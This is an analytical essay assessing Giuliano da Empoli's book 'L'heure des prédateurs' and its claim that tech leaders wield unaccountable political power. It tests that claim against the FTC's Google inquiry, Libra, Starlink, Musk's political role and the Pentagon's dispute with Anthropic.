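# Giuliano da Empoli on tech leaders as unaccountable political power in "L'heure des prédateurs"

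## What is "L'heure des prédateurs", and how good a witness is its author?

*L'heure des prédateurs* (2025) is a short political essay by Giuliano da Empoli, an Italian-Swiss writer and former government adviser. Da Empoli argues that the heads of the largest technology companies have become unelected political rulers and allied themselves with Donald Trump and other strongmen, and that democratic leaders have mostly submitted. Gallimard published the book in Paris on 3 April 2025, and Pushkin Press published Sam Taylor's English translation, *The Hour of the Predator*, on 9 October. French readers bought 200,000 copies in the first two months, according to Liberties' *Europe's New Court Intellectual* (2026), a largely hostile essay, and 366,000 by September 2026, according to the journalist Nicolas Gastineau's *Giuliano da Empoli, la revanche du Florentin (2/2) Italien vs Prédateurs* (2026).

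Much of the book's appeal comes from its author's having been in the room, so his career bears on how far to believe him.

### From Renzi's adviser to novelist

Da Empoli, who is 53, grew up close to government. His father, Antonio, advised the Italian prime minister Bettino Craxi on economics and survived a shooting by the Red Brigades in 1986. Da Empoli served as deputy mayor for culture in Florence and, from 2014 to 2016, as a senior adviser to Matteo Renzi, the centre-left prime minister. In 2016 he founded Volta, a think tank in Milan. It belonged to Global Progress, a network of politicians and advisers who hoped to "modernise" the left in Tony Blair's manner. Gastineau (2026), in *Giuliano da Empoli, la revanche du Florentin (1/2)*, explains this as making the left more moderate, more open to markets and readier to deregulate. Gastineau also reports that da Empoli ran for the Italian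 Senate in Tuscany in 2018 and lost. He settled in Paris in 2019 and now teaches at Sciences Po, the city's institute of political studies.

He became famous for his novel *Le mage du Kremlin* (*The Wizard of the Kremlin*), which appeared in 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its main character, Vadim Baranov, is a thinly disguised Vladislav Surkov, the strategist who helped build Vladimir Putin's rule. The novel won the Académie française's prize for fiction and had sold 930,000 copies by the time Gastineau wrote. Olivier Assayas's film of it, with Jude Law as Putin, reached cinemas in January 2026.

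Da Empoli's novels and essays draw on each other. Desbrières (2026), in *Avis “Le Fondateur”*, a review for a bookseller's magazine, observes that his essays seem to prepare for his fiction. *Le mage du Kremlin* took shape while he was writing a study of the strategists behind Europe's populist parties. *Le Fondateur*, his October 2026 novel about a data magnate modelled on the investor Peter Thiel, extends *L'heure des prédateurs* in the same way. Da Empoli also told Prospect's *Meet the 21st century’s apex predators* (2025) that he was working on a novel when "reality kept intruding" and he broke off to write *L'heure des prédateurs*. Readers can therefore expect him to pick out telling details and leave out whatever slows the scene, as a novelist would.

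### The scribe and the emperor

*La hora de los depredadores*, the Spanish edition (da Empoli, 2025), retells the fall of the Aztec empire before its first chapter. When news arrives that Hernán Cortés has landed, the emperor Moctezuma II summons his closest advisers. Some want to drive the intruders out at once, which the imperial army could do easily, since the Spaniards number only a few hundred. Others hesitate because the first reports describe men in metal that arrows cannot pierce, who ride huge beasts like deer and kill with tubes of fire and thunder, and because their bearded white leader might be Quetzalcoatl, the banished god, come home.

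Moctezuma, torn between the two camps, does what da Empoli thinks any politician does in such a spot: he decides not to decide. He sends the strangers an embassy loaded with gifts, to impress them with the splendour of his realm, and forbids them to approach the capital. He had hoped to avoid war at the price of dishonour, and he got both. (The phrasing recalls the verdict on the Munich agreement usually attributed to Churchill, and the charge is the same one, appeasement.)

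In da Empoli's analogy, the Aztecs are the political leaders of the Western democracies over the past three decades. In the Prospect interview he described his Aztec emperors as "the old political class, right and left". The Spaniards are the "tech conquistadors", and their thunder and lightning are the internet, social networks and AI. He casts himself as an Aztec scribe, who records the end of one world and the arrival of another through images more than concepts.

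The comparison is vivid, and it fits in one respect that matters to da Empoli, since the side that hesitated was the stronger one at the start. It fits less well with the companies' legal position. Cortés came from outside Aztec law and owed it nothing, whereas the technology companies grew up under the laws of the democracies and still rely on those states' courts and contracts. A government that can still legislate is not in the position of a conquered emperor. Da Empoli seems to accept at least part of this. Interviewed in Montreal in November 2026 by Glorieux (2026), in *L'auteur européen Giuliano da Empoli explore la quête de pouvoir*, he still spoke of an "alliance of predators", but he thought democracies such as Canada could resist it. He also said that "we are facing men", not gods, a point on which Moctezuma's advisers had been unsure.

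Da Empoli uses three overlapping terms. "Predators" is the broadest and covers political strongmen and tech chiefs, whoever gains from disorder and accepts no limits on his power. "Borgians" are the same people likened to Cesare Borgia, the Renaissance duke whom Machiavelli took as his model of how to seize power: part fox and part lion, able both to flatter men and to subdue them. "Tech conquistadors" are only the heads of the large platform and AI companies, such as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, is therefore a predator and a Borgian but not a tech conquistador. Da Empoli told Prospect that he chose "hour" over "age" or "era" because he meant the book as a snapshot of a moment.

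Da Empoli's broad terms presuppose part of his argument. In his Saudi chapter he compares Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman with Borgia, who massacred his enemies at Senigallia in 1502. In November 2017 bin Salman turned the Ritz-Carlton in Riyadh into a prison for roughly 300 of the kingdom's most powerful men, and his interrogators tortured some of them. Musk and Altman have done nothing of the kind. Putting all three under one name assumes that what they share matters more than what separates them, which the book has to establish. Readers who adopt the name tend to adopt the grouping too. The abstract of Ikenberry's (2026) *Foreign Affairs* review, *The Hour of the Predator*, groups autocrats and tech billionaires into a single "new global power elite".

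### Who brought him there?

After the Aztec prologue, the book is a series of scenes: the United Nations General Assembly in September 2024, an Obama Foundation dinner, the hotel in Riyadh, a closed meeting on AI in Lisbon. Da Empoli had years of practice at this kind of observation. Filippo Sensi, who was Renzi's spokesman and is now a senator, told Gastineau that da Empoli wanted to be the third person in the room, who says nothing and notices what the minister cannot see. Sensi also appears in the book, as "Filippo". On Renzi's foreign trips, the two men ended each day by rating how much it had resembled each of three television series. The usual result was ten per cent *The West Wing* (capable people who mean well), twenty per cent *House of Cards* (ruthless schemers) and seventy per cent *Veep* (people unfit for their jobs who stumble from one embarrassment to the next).

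The United Nations chapter shows the method at its best. An Iranian bodyguard plants himself outside the room where his president is talking to Emmanuel Macron. A French guard orders him away, saying that he is armed and on French territory. An American agent joins in and tells him that he is on American territory. While the Frenchman is briefly confused, the Iranian steps back to his post. Meanwhile the two presidents exchange set speeches, and the only progress comes afterwards, when an Iranian official and Macron's diplomatic adviser swap mobile numbers. These details, which no communiqué would record, help explain how such meetings work.

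The critic in Liberties wondered what a novelist was doing there, complained that the book never explains it, and learned online that Macron had brought him. The complaint is about half right. Macron introduces da Empoli to Brazil's President Lula as "another writer", and French diplomats tell him their stories between meetings, so an attentive reader can tell that he is with the French delegation. But da Empoli does not say who invited him, or in what capacity. The connection was not secret, since Prospect mentioned his work with the delegation two months before the Liberties essay appeared. Still, a host decides what a guest has access to, and readers cannot allow for that if they do not know the terms of the invitation.

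The account of Riyadh raises the same difficulty. Liberties asks whether da Empoli met bin Salman, and whether someone had invited him to the prince's annual investment conference. Prospect reports that the book shows the prince working the room as a smiling "friendly giant", so da Empoli presumably saw him up close, though how he came to be there remains unexplained.

Liberties also calls him "an intellectual-for-hire for Europe's political elites". He and Macron are on first-name terms and sometimes have lunch together. Gastineau reports that in November 2025 Macron presented him with the Legion of Honour and, playing on the title of the novel, called him "the sage of the Élysée". In January 2026 da Empoli took part in a discussion at Sciences Po with the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen. By the critic's account, he did not challenge her case for rearmament, and a student had to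 ask how buying American fighter jets fitted with European independence. These examples show friendship and deference, but the Liberties essay gives no evidence that anyone paid for his opinions.

The critic's stronger point is that da Empoli's closeness to political leaders may have kept some things out of the book. Europe's leaders appear mostly in the background. The prologue harshly accuses Western leaders, but only as a group. In the United Nations chapter, Keir Starmer appears in a joke about an umbrella, and Macron comes across as a busy mediator.

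Da Empoli's own past also gives him a stake in the story. He served in government during the three decades he condemns, and he moved among people who favoured light regulation on principle. He has some reason to remember them as bewildered by technology companies, when they may have acted partly out of conviction. His years with Renzi may also colour his view of the strongmen. Giovanni Orsina, a specialist in Italian politics at Luiss university in Rome, told Gastineau that Renzi had tried to beat populism by outrunning it, and Gastineau recognises the same cult of speed in the book's predators.

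### What a scene can prove

A reviewer who enjoyed the book makes a different complaint in The Spectator Australia's *The new power players running the world* (2025). The reviewer calls the book a series of impressionistic vignettes, some from personal experience and others familiar from the news, and says it is "not evidencing, let alone proving, its thesis". For example, da Empoli takes seriously the boasts of Cambridge Analytica, a defunct consultancy that claimed it could swing elections by targeting individual voters, and he imagines conversations with its chief executive. The reviewer had investigated the firm and found a minor player that had virtually no part in the Brexit vote or Trump's election, but suggests that this may be a case where details do not matter. That seems too generous, because whether a firm could really move an election is close to the centre of a book about the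 political power of technology.

Other reviewers were warmer. The American distributor's page for da Empoli's *The Hour of the Predator* quotes the *Economist*, the *Financial Times* and the historian Anne Applebaum, who recommends it as indispensable for understanding current politics. Publishers choose such quotes to sell books. Most of these praise the book's wit and observation, and few address whether its thesis is true.

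In the Prospect interview, da Empoli defends his approach by saying that calling an adversary bad or mad satisfies one's own side but is of little use in dealing with him. He thinks it is more useful "to try to get into their logic". He makes a related claim in the book when discussing Surkov, saying that people who have been at the centre of power, however manipulative they are, have a relevance that outside observers mostly lack.

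This is a fair reply to anyone who finds him too fascinated by the people he describes. But it does not meet the request for proof, and his uneven access weakens it. He worked beside politicians for years, so he can draw on experience when he describes what a prime minister fears. He has met tech chiefs mainly as visitors or fellow speakers. In the United Nations chapter, his account of Surkov's conduct in the Ukraine negotiations relies on what two French diplomats told him.

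Da Empoli admits that he does not know what Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky said when they met alone in the Ukrainian delegation's basement office. After about half an hour, Macron opens the door, visibly upset, and starts to leave. Zelensky follows him, close to tears, takes hold of him from behind and whispers something. They talk tensely for another minute, until Macron's jaw relaxes. "It's an idea," Macron says, and leaves. The passage is good evidence of Ukraine's desperation that week and of how much Zelensky wanted from France, but not of what he asked for or whether he got it.

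The prologue's sketch of an oligarch who flies in to be courted by a head of government is weaker evidence. Da Empoli says that he has watched such meetings more times than he can count and that the scene is the same in every capital, but he gives no name, date or city, and he supplies the visitor's private thoughts, so nobody could check the account. Even a fully documented meeting would show only that one politician fawned on one executive. It would take statutes, contracts and court files to establish how often this happens and whether any government gave up a law or a tax as a result. The French defence ministry's library catalogue lists *L'heure des prédateurs* at 151 pages, with a two-page bibliography.

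## Why does he say that tech chiefs hold political power without answering for it?

Da Empoli (2025) makes his argument most briefly in *The unholy alliance*, a *Financial Times* essay published twelve days before the book's English edition. He argues that public debate has moved onto platforms whose owners make the rules, and that these owners, who once worked quietly with mainstream politicians, now contest the state's control of money and force. In the book, he also alleges that Google escaped an antitrust case as a favour after helping Barack Obama, and predicts that AI will complete the transfer of power. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

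### Who makes the rules online?

Da Empoli argues in the essay that each country's laws and customs constrained politicians as long as they competed in public squares and traditional media. Online, "the only rules are those of internet platforms". He calls the result a "digital Somalia", "a failed state as big as the planet", where digital warlords and their militias make the rules. In the interview with Prospect, he went further and called the tech chiefs' power "pure sovereignty".

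He supports the image with an idea from military history. Wars are rare in periods when defending is cheaper than attacking, and they multiply when the reverse is true. Da Empoli thinks the internet has made attacking cheaper, because a disinformation campaign costs nothing and defending against one is almost impossible. Liberal democracies could therefore end like the small Italian republics of the early sixteenth century. The book makes a similar point about drones and cyberwarfare using the Battle of Anghiari in 1440, which Gibson (2025), in *The Borgias of the modern world*, describes as a one-day fight between paid soldiers with few casualties.

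But a cheap campaign is dangerous only if it works, so da Empoli's trust in Cambridge Analytica's boasts matters most here. The Spectator Australia's reviewer, who found the boasts overblown, suspects that he believed them partly because they suited his story, and warns that he "may not be entirely reliable" as a narrator. If such a famous case of online manipulation had little effect, low cost alone cannot show that republics are in danger.

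The Somalia image also conflates a failed state, where nobody can enforce a rule across the whole territory, with a platform, where the owner can enforce almost any rule at once, which is closer to absolute monarchy. A better example than any in the essay comes from leaked internal memos of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American antitrust agency. The programmer Luu, who has worked at Google and on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, summarised them. According to the agency's lawyers, Google copied customer reviews from Yelp, a site that rates local businesses, into its own local listings, and threatened to remove Yelp from search results when it objected. A Google executive, Marissa Mayer, testified that it was extraordinarily difficult to remove Yelp from the local listings or the search results without removing it from both. After Yelp sent a formal legal demand, Google took Yelp's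 content down immediately.

Yelp's experience supports da Empoli on the owner's power, but the state was also involved. In January 2013 Google promised the FTC that websites could keep their content out of its specialised listings without being penalised in general search. American courts had also given Google much of its freedom. In *SearchKing v. Google*, a court held that the company's rankings were constitutionally protected opinion, so Google would not be liable even if it manipulated them maliciously. Other countries need not make the same legal choice in the owner's favour.

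### Did Obama's regulators repay a favour?

"Before Musk, there was Eric Schmidt," da Empoli writes in the book. Schmidt had run Google for a decade and was its executive chairman in 2012, when he helped Obama's re-election campaign with Narwhal, a program that gathered and combined voter data. The *Financial Times* essay rates his help as no less important than Elon Musk's was to Donald Trump in 2024. Da Empoli adds, in a sentence quoted by Liberties, that an "anti-trust committee" had begun legal action against Google and dropped it two weeks after Obama won. He does not say outright that one thing caused the other, but readers will surely infer it.

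Most of that sentence is wrong. Obama won on 6 November 2012, and the FTC announced its decision eight weeks later, on 3 January 2013. The FTC had investigated for 19 months but had not started legal action. Its chairman, Jon Leibowitz, told reporters at the FTC's *Google Press Conference* (2013) that it had never issued a complaint over the search practices.

The five commissioners voted unanimously to drop the allegation of "search bias", that Google favoured its own services in search results and pushed rivals down. But they also voted four to one to order Google to stop using certain patents to try to keep competitors' phones, tablets and games consoles off the market, and Google made binding promises on two other practices.

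The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013) explains why the agency dropped its inquiry into search bias. The commissioners accepted that Google had demoted comparison-shopping sites, which lost much of their traffic. But they concluded that Google had made the changes mainly to improve its results, and noted that competing search engines had made many similar changes.

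Da Empoli is on firmer ground if he means only that the regulator let something go. The lawyers' main memo is dated 8 August 2012, three months before the election. The lawyers and the agency's economists disagreed about almost everything except search bias, as Luu's summary shows:

| Practice | FTC lawyers | FTC economists | Outcome in January 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search bias | Do not sue, though a close call | Do not sue | Closed, 5–0 |
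| Copying rivals' content | Act | Do not act | Google promised to stop |
| Limits on managing ads across rival platforms | Act | Do not act | Google promised to stop |
| Exclusive search deals with other websites | Act | Do not act | No order or promise |
| Exclusive search deals with Apple and mobile carriers | Seek a binding settlement | Do not act | No order or promise |

The last row turned out to matter most. The lawyers reported that Google was the default search engine on 86 per cent of mobile devices. EPIC's *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021), a notice from a privacy group, explains that the Commission rejected their advice because it considered mobile search a small part of the market. The economists put mobile at 8 per cent of searches. The lawyers cited Google's own documents, which put it at 17.3 per cent in 2011, up from 9.5 per cent in 2010.

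Suspicion of a political motive is older than da Empoli's book. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google employees had met White House officials almost weekly since 2009, according to MediaPost's *FTC Defends Decision Not To Prosecute Google*. Three commissioners who had taken part in the decision not to prosecute Google, and so were defending their own votes, replied in a statement from the FTC (2015) that the newspaper had not offered "a single fact" to show that such meetings affected the outcome. They added that the decision on search matched the recommendations of the agency's lawyers and economists. The statement was accurate about search bias but evasive about the mobile contracts, since it says only that Google had made commitments about "certain" other practices that worried the staff.

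Even if the gap had been two weeks, the timing would show only that the decision came after the election. Establishing a trade would require evidence such as a message or an instruction, a commissioner who changed sides without new evidence, or a gentler standard than the FTC applied to similar companies. Luu's summary of the memos contains none of these. Two of the five commissioners were Republicans and had no obvious reason to reward Obama's helper.

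The FTC was also under pressure to bring a case against Google. *The FTC Did Not ‘Fumble the Future’ in Its Google Search Investigation* (Manne and Auer, 2021) points to strong political incentives to do so, and EPIC reports that Amazon and Facebook privately urged the agency to act. The sequence fits da Empoli's suspicion in one respect, because the lawyers gave their main advice before the election and the commissioners set part of it aside afterwards, but it fits an ordinary disagreement just as well.

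Two rival explanations of the outcome don't involve favouritism. Manne and Auer defend it on its merits, arguing that Google was competing for customers when it paid for the default position on a phone, and that some of the money reached them as cheaper phones. Luu finds the economists' memo indefensible, but blames officials who did not understand the industry and an antitrust philosophy that made Obama's appointees wary of intervening. To an outsider, Luu's explanation seems only partly more likely, because the agency's general counsel, Willard Tom, thought that the case might be good but would be "a novel one", and courts had already dismissed several similar suits.

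The FTC's leniency had consequences, whatever its motive. Ken Heyer, a senior FTC economist who opposed a suit, suggested finding out how much Google paid to be the default search engine, since nobody would pay heavily for a worthless advantage. Luu found no sign that anyone checked. Google paid Apple $1 billion in 2014. By 2022 the payment had grown to an estimated $20 billion, according to Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, under Trump, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used such payments to illegally maintain its search monopoly.

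### Money and force

In the *Financial Times* essay, da Empoli says that tech oligarchs now challenge rulers for the last two attributes of sovereignty, "currency and the monopoly of force". He gives no example of either. Facebook's attempt to launch a currency and Musk's satellite service in Ukraine are the obvious test cases, but they support different conclusions about his claim.

Facebook, one of the richest companies in the world, announced the currency, Libra, in June 2019. A reserve of national currencies and government debt would back it, an association of companies in Geneva would run it, and Facebook's more than two billion users could send it to one another. France's finance minister said he would not allow it on European soil. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal pulled out within four months. The project shrank to a token tied to the dollar and changed its name to Diem. After American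 regulators made clear it could not go ahead, it sold its assets to a California bank in January 2022, without having issued a coin. Other firms do issue private tokens, but these are tied to the dollar instead of replacing it, and since 2025 a federal statute has set rules for their issuers.

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, supports da Empoli's argument much better. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk for help on Twitter, and SpaceX switched on the service within hours. Ukraine's army came to rely on it for communications and for guiding drones. Later that year, Ukraine wanted coverage extended to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk has said he refused because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Even people who think the decision was prudent may find it alarming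 that Musk could make it without a parliamentary vote or any possibility of court review.

Musk had a veto over one operation because he controlled a service that a state's army needed, but he did not command any force. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which brought at least part of the arrangement under a government's terms. SpaceX also needs American launch licences and earns a large share of its income from public contracts.

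The two cases probably differ because of how much each government needed the company. Regulators could take their time over Libra because nobody depended on it and, as a currency, it needed access to banks they already supervised. Ukraine was at war and had no substitute. Da Empoli's claim is therefore too broad, but it describes a real danger wherever a state relies on a single private supplier for something essential.

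### AI and the meeting in Lisbon

Da Empoli expects AI to deepen this dependence, and he builds his case around the 2023 Lisbon meeting of Bilderberg, a private annual conference for political and business leaders. There, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, described the future to an audience that included Henry Kissinger, NATO secretary general Jens Stoltenberg, and "two or three heads of government".

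In Prospect's retelling, the two men say that AI will never be able to explain how it makes its decisions, and the listeners sink into their seats. Gibson quotes da Empoli's conclusion that "there was not the slightest point of contact" between these leaders' experience and the world the "two popes of AI" described. Da Empoli thinks the machine on offer would require faith, since nobody could check its reasoning, whereas an official might have hoped for one that made government more efficient.

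The account is da Empoli's own, and he was a participant, since Liberties places him on the stage with Altman and Hassabis. Bilderberg lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so the others are unlikely to confirm or correct him in public. He also infers a good deal from posture. Prime ministers who slump during a panel may be contemplating the end of human autonomy, or they may be tired. The word "never" may also be too strong. Researchers at Altman's and Hassabis's companies study how models reach their answers, and a speaker's remark about present limits could easily have become a claim about permanent ones when it was retold.

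After this scene, da Empoli writes that AI has "escaped all regulatory control" and belongs to private companies that "have elevated themselves to the rank of nation states". The first part was untrue when the book appeared in April 2025, because the European Union's AI Act had been in force since the previous August. It is closer to the truth for the United States. In the week of the Lisbon meeting, Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, but Congress had still not set up a licensing system two years later. The industry had hardly escaped regulation there, since it had asked for rules that legislators did not pass.

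The comparison with nation states has similar limits. AI companies make decisions that affect the public, and governments court them much as they do foreign powers. But these companies cannot tax or imprison anyone, and they need governments' permission to build data centres and export their technology.

His comparison with Franz Kafka is more original. Opex News' *« L'heure des prédateurs » de Giuliano da Empoli*, an admiring review, reports that he treats *The Trial* and *The Castle* as the real novels of anticipation about AI. In the first, a court prosecutes a man without telling him the charge. In the second, a land surveyor tries in vain to reach the officials who could settle his position. The parallel with AI is that people who never learn the reasons for a decision cannot contest it, even if they have a right of appeal on paper. This is a serious point about accountability, and it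 would apply to an AI system that refused someone a loan or a visa, even if its makers had the best intentions.

The reference to Kafka, however, fits badly with the rest of the book. Kafka's courts and offices belong to the authorities, and nobody in them seems to be in charge, whereas da Empoli's conquistadors are named individuals who know what they want. If the trouble with AI is that no one can explain its decisions, removing Altman would not help, and a public agency using the same system would be just as opaque. The law can deal with some of this by requiring whoever uses the system to explain its decisions. American lenders, for instance, must tell applicants why they were refused credit.

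### Not elected, not regulated, not punishable

"Unaccountable" can mean that nobody elected the holder of power, that no rules bind him, or that nobody can punish him when he breaks them. Da Empoli shifts between these meanings, and his evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The fact that nobody elected the tech chiefs does not establish much, because nobody elects American federal judges, central bankers or newspaper owners either. Democracies tolerate unelected power when someone else can overrule or remove its holder. Da Empoli could have made more of how hard tech chiefs are to remove. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

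His evidence shows gaps and leniency in regulation, not an absence of it. Libra failed because regulators opposed it. In the Google case that he presents as a surrender, the FTC issued an order on patents and obtained promises on two other practices, but left alone the exclusive contracts that mattered most. Starlink's refusal at Sevastopol comes closest to a decision that no public authority could control, but he does not mention it in the essay.

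Punishment is the hardest of the three to judge, and Google's later history supports da Empoli's argument better than his own account of 2012 does. Two federal judges have found that the company broke the law, so it is still subject to the courts. But in September 2025 Mehta declined to ban the payments for default placement, partly because he thought competition from AI might weaken Google's hold on search. In the second case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had coerced publishers into using its advertising software, but in September 2026 she declined to order the sale of the businesses involved.

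Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs on the government's side, complains that both judges let Google keep the weapons it had used illegally. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 antitrust enforcers asked an appeals court to reverse the search decision that lets Google go on sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The court could hear arguments as early as 9 December. So far, the record supports a narrower charge than da Empoli's. The law can reach a company like Google, but it took more than a decade from the start of the FTC's inquiry to do so and has left the business largely intact.

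## Why does he think tech chiefs side with Trump and other strongmen?

Courts and regulators have at least slowed companies like Google. Da Empoli's larger worry is that the tech chiefs no longer intend to tolerate courts or regulators, and have found political allies who feel the same way. In his *Financial Times* essay, he calls this alliance "structural", meaning that it would exist whatever Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg thought of Donald Trump. This is his most ambitious claim about the tech chiefs, and events since 2024 support only part of it.

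### A common enemy

Da Empoli argues that until recently, business elites relied on moderate politicians of left and right who were hard to tell apart and who governed by market rules, sometimes softened for social reasons. He calls this the Davos consensus, after the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum meets, and he thinks it has collapsed. The new tech chiefs had little use for it because they had made their names by upsetting existing arrangements.

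Da Empoli then argues that tech chiefs side with nationalist leaders such as Trump, Argentina's Javier Milei and Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro because the two groups are alike. Almost all of them, he says, are eccentrics who had to break rules to get ahead. They distrust experts, despise politicians and officials as weak and hypocritical, and believe that they can bend reality by acting fast. He adds that both groups draw their power from the "digital insurrection", apparently the revolt against established authority that the internet made possible. Neither will accept a limit on gaining more power, and the old elites and their rules stand in the way of both.

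Similarity of character can't explain much of why tech chiefs side with strongmen. Sundar Pichai of Google and Tim Cook of Apple rose as salaried managers and aren't known as eccentric rule-breakers. Yet both attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to *Fragile Leviathan?*, an essay by the economist Cédric Durand in New Left Review. Pichai sat in the front row with Zuckerberg, Musk and Jeff Bezos, and Cook sat further back with Sam Altman.

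The claim about the source of power is more persuasive, at least for Musk and Zuckerberg, who own platforms where populists thrive. It is less persuasive for Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips, or for the investor Peter Thiel, whose company Palantir sells data analysis to governments.

Tech chiefs and strongmen such as Trump are natural allies, in da Empoli's view, but they spent years on opposite sides because the tech chiefs were biding their time. In his account, they were eager to show their superiority over "the dinosaurs of politics" but did not feel strong enough to challenge them, so they practised diplomacy, as Eric Schmidt did with Barack Obama. Trump's re-election in November 2024 gave them the confidence to fight openly.

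This explanation is hard to test because it treats tech chiefs' friendship with Democrats as concealment and their friendship with Trump as sincere. It is also hard to reconcile with January 2021, when Twitter banned Trump two days after his supporters stormed the Capitol. Twitter was strong enough to silence a sitting president, yet it used that strength on behalf of the old order.

The dates also pose a problem for da Empoli's account. *The shifting politics of Big Tech* (Walker, 2026), a review of the journalist Jacob Silverman's book *Gilded Rage*, dates the change to the summer of 2024. Trump looked likely to win after surviving an assassination attempt, and he chose JD Vance, a protégé of Thiel, as his running mate. Musk and the investor David Sacks backed them, so the boldest tech chiefs had publicly taken sides months before the vote. Da Empoli's turning point better fits those who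 came out for Trump later, but people who wait until the winner is known may be looking for safety more than for a fight.

Zuckerberg had reason to side with Trump. In a book published in September 2024, Trump threatened him with life in prison if he interfered in the election. The following January, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts. Trump said "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to the threats.

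Da Empoli concedes that the allies want different futures. He thinks the populists seem to have stepped out of the late Roman empire, while the tech conquistadors look towards a "post-human" world in which machines surpass or merge with people. He also mentions their dispute over H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners. Eight days before the essay appeared, Trump had imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications, though the tech industry badly wanted these workers. Da Empoli thinks the allies' disagreements are outweighed by a shared enemy and a shared strategy, which he sums up as killing all the lawyers. That may be true for a while, but because the allies agree mainly on whom to defeat, they will have less reason to stay together if they win.

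### Musk, Trump and the European far right

Musk is da Empoli's main example and the one that best fits his argument. He spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 elections, most of it to help Trump. Trump then put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new office meant to cut federal spending and staff. Durand notes that the order creating DOGE promised it access to unclassified data from every government agency, and that its first task was to reform federal hiring. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had once raised money for Democrats, helped Musk find recruits, according to The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*. Musk, an unelected businessman with large public contracts, was now deciding the future of officials, including some who regulated his companies.

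But Musk had this power only as long as Trump allowed it. In March 2025 Trump told his cabinet that the department heads, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss. Musk left the government at the end of May and within days called Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination". He said Trump would have lost the election without him, and Trump suggested cancelling his government contracts. Musk then threatened to retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA needed to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but Musk backed down first, withdrawing the threat within hours. In July he announced a new political party but did little to build it.

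Da Empoli opens his essay with a speech Musk gave by video that September to a London rally organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Musk told the crowd that "violence is coming" and called for the dissolution of parliament. Da Empoli thinks it would be a huge mistake to put this down to one billionaire's eccentricity, and he cites Musk's support for Bolsonaro and for Germany's far-right AfD.

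The timing of Musk's speech supports da Empoli's case. Musk and Trump were still estranged and did not shake hands in public until eight days after the rally, so Musk was not simply courting the president. A purely commercial motive is also hard to find, because Musk's politics had probably driven away Tesla customers in Europe. Conviction explains the speech better than opportunism does, but the conviction was Musk's own. Pichai, Cook, Altman and Zuckerberg did not speak at the rally or campaign for the AfD, and da Empoli gives no other example of a tech chief who did anything similar.

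Since then Musk has returned to Trump's side. By mid-October 2026 he had spent about $366 million on the midterm elections, $276 million of it since July (de Guzman, 2026, *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again*). This was already more than he spent in 2024. MPR News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) describes the money as an attempt to save the Republican majorities in Congress. On 29 September Musk stood beside Trump, Zuckerberg and Huang at the White House after a meeting on AI. Nine days later Trump gave him the National Medal of Science at a ceremony that also honoured Huang, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Microsoft's Satya Nadella (Neal, 2026, *Musk’s Jaw-Dropping Secret Scramble to Save Trump Exposed*).

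The reconciliation gives some support to structural convergence, because an alliance based on personal liking should have ended with the quarrel. Mutual need would also explain it, since Trump's party wanted money and Musk had learned how much SpaceX stood to lose. It is unclear whether the $366 million reflects control over politicians or dependence on them.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The Trump administration's court fight with Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, is evidence against treating tech chiefs and strongmen as one camp. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep suppliers who might endanger military systems out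 of defence work.

Anthropic sued and has so far won one case and lost another. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web, in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), reports that the company asked on 13 October for a rehearing. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

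The dispute counts against da Empoli on who commands whom. The Trump administration punished Anthropic for setting terms, and the company turned for protection to lawyers and judges, the people he thinks tech chiefs want to sweep away. The industry also did not act as one. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the administration's break with Anthropic in February 2026, although Altman said it contained similar limits.

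The appeals court majority, however, accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That is close to da Empoli's own complaint about private companies holding powers that belong to the state. A reader who dislikes Musk's veto over a Ukrainian attack should feel at least awkward cheering when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims a say over American weapons, even if his reasons are much better. The cases differ, though, because Anthropic asked for its limits openly, in advance and in a contract, and the government could switch to another supplier, which Ukraine could not.

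The case therefore supports da Empoli's concern about dependence much better than his theory of an alliance. It also suggests that the government alone may sometimes be the "predator" who tolerates no limits.

### Fear, money and unruly engineers

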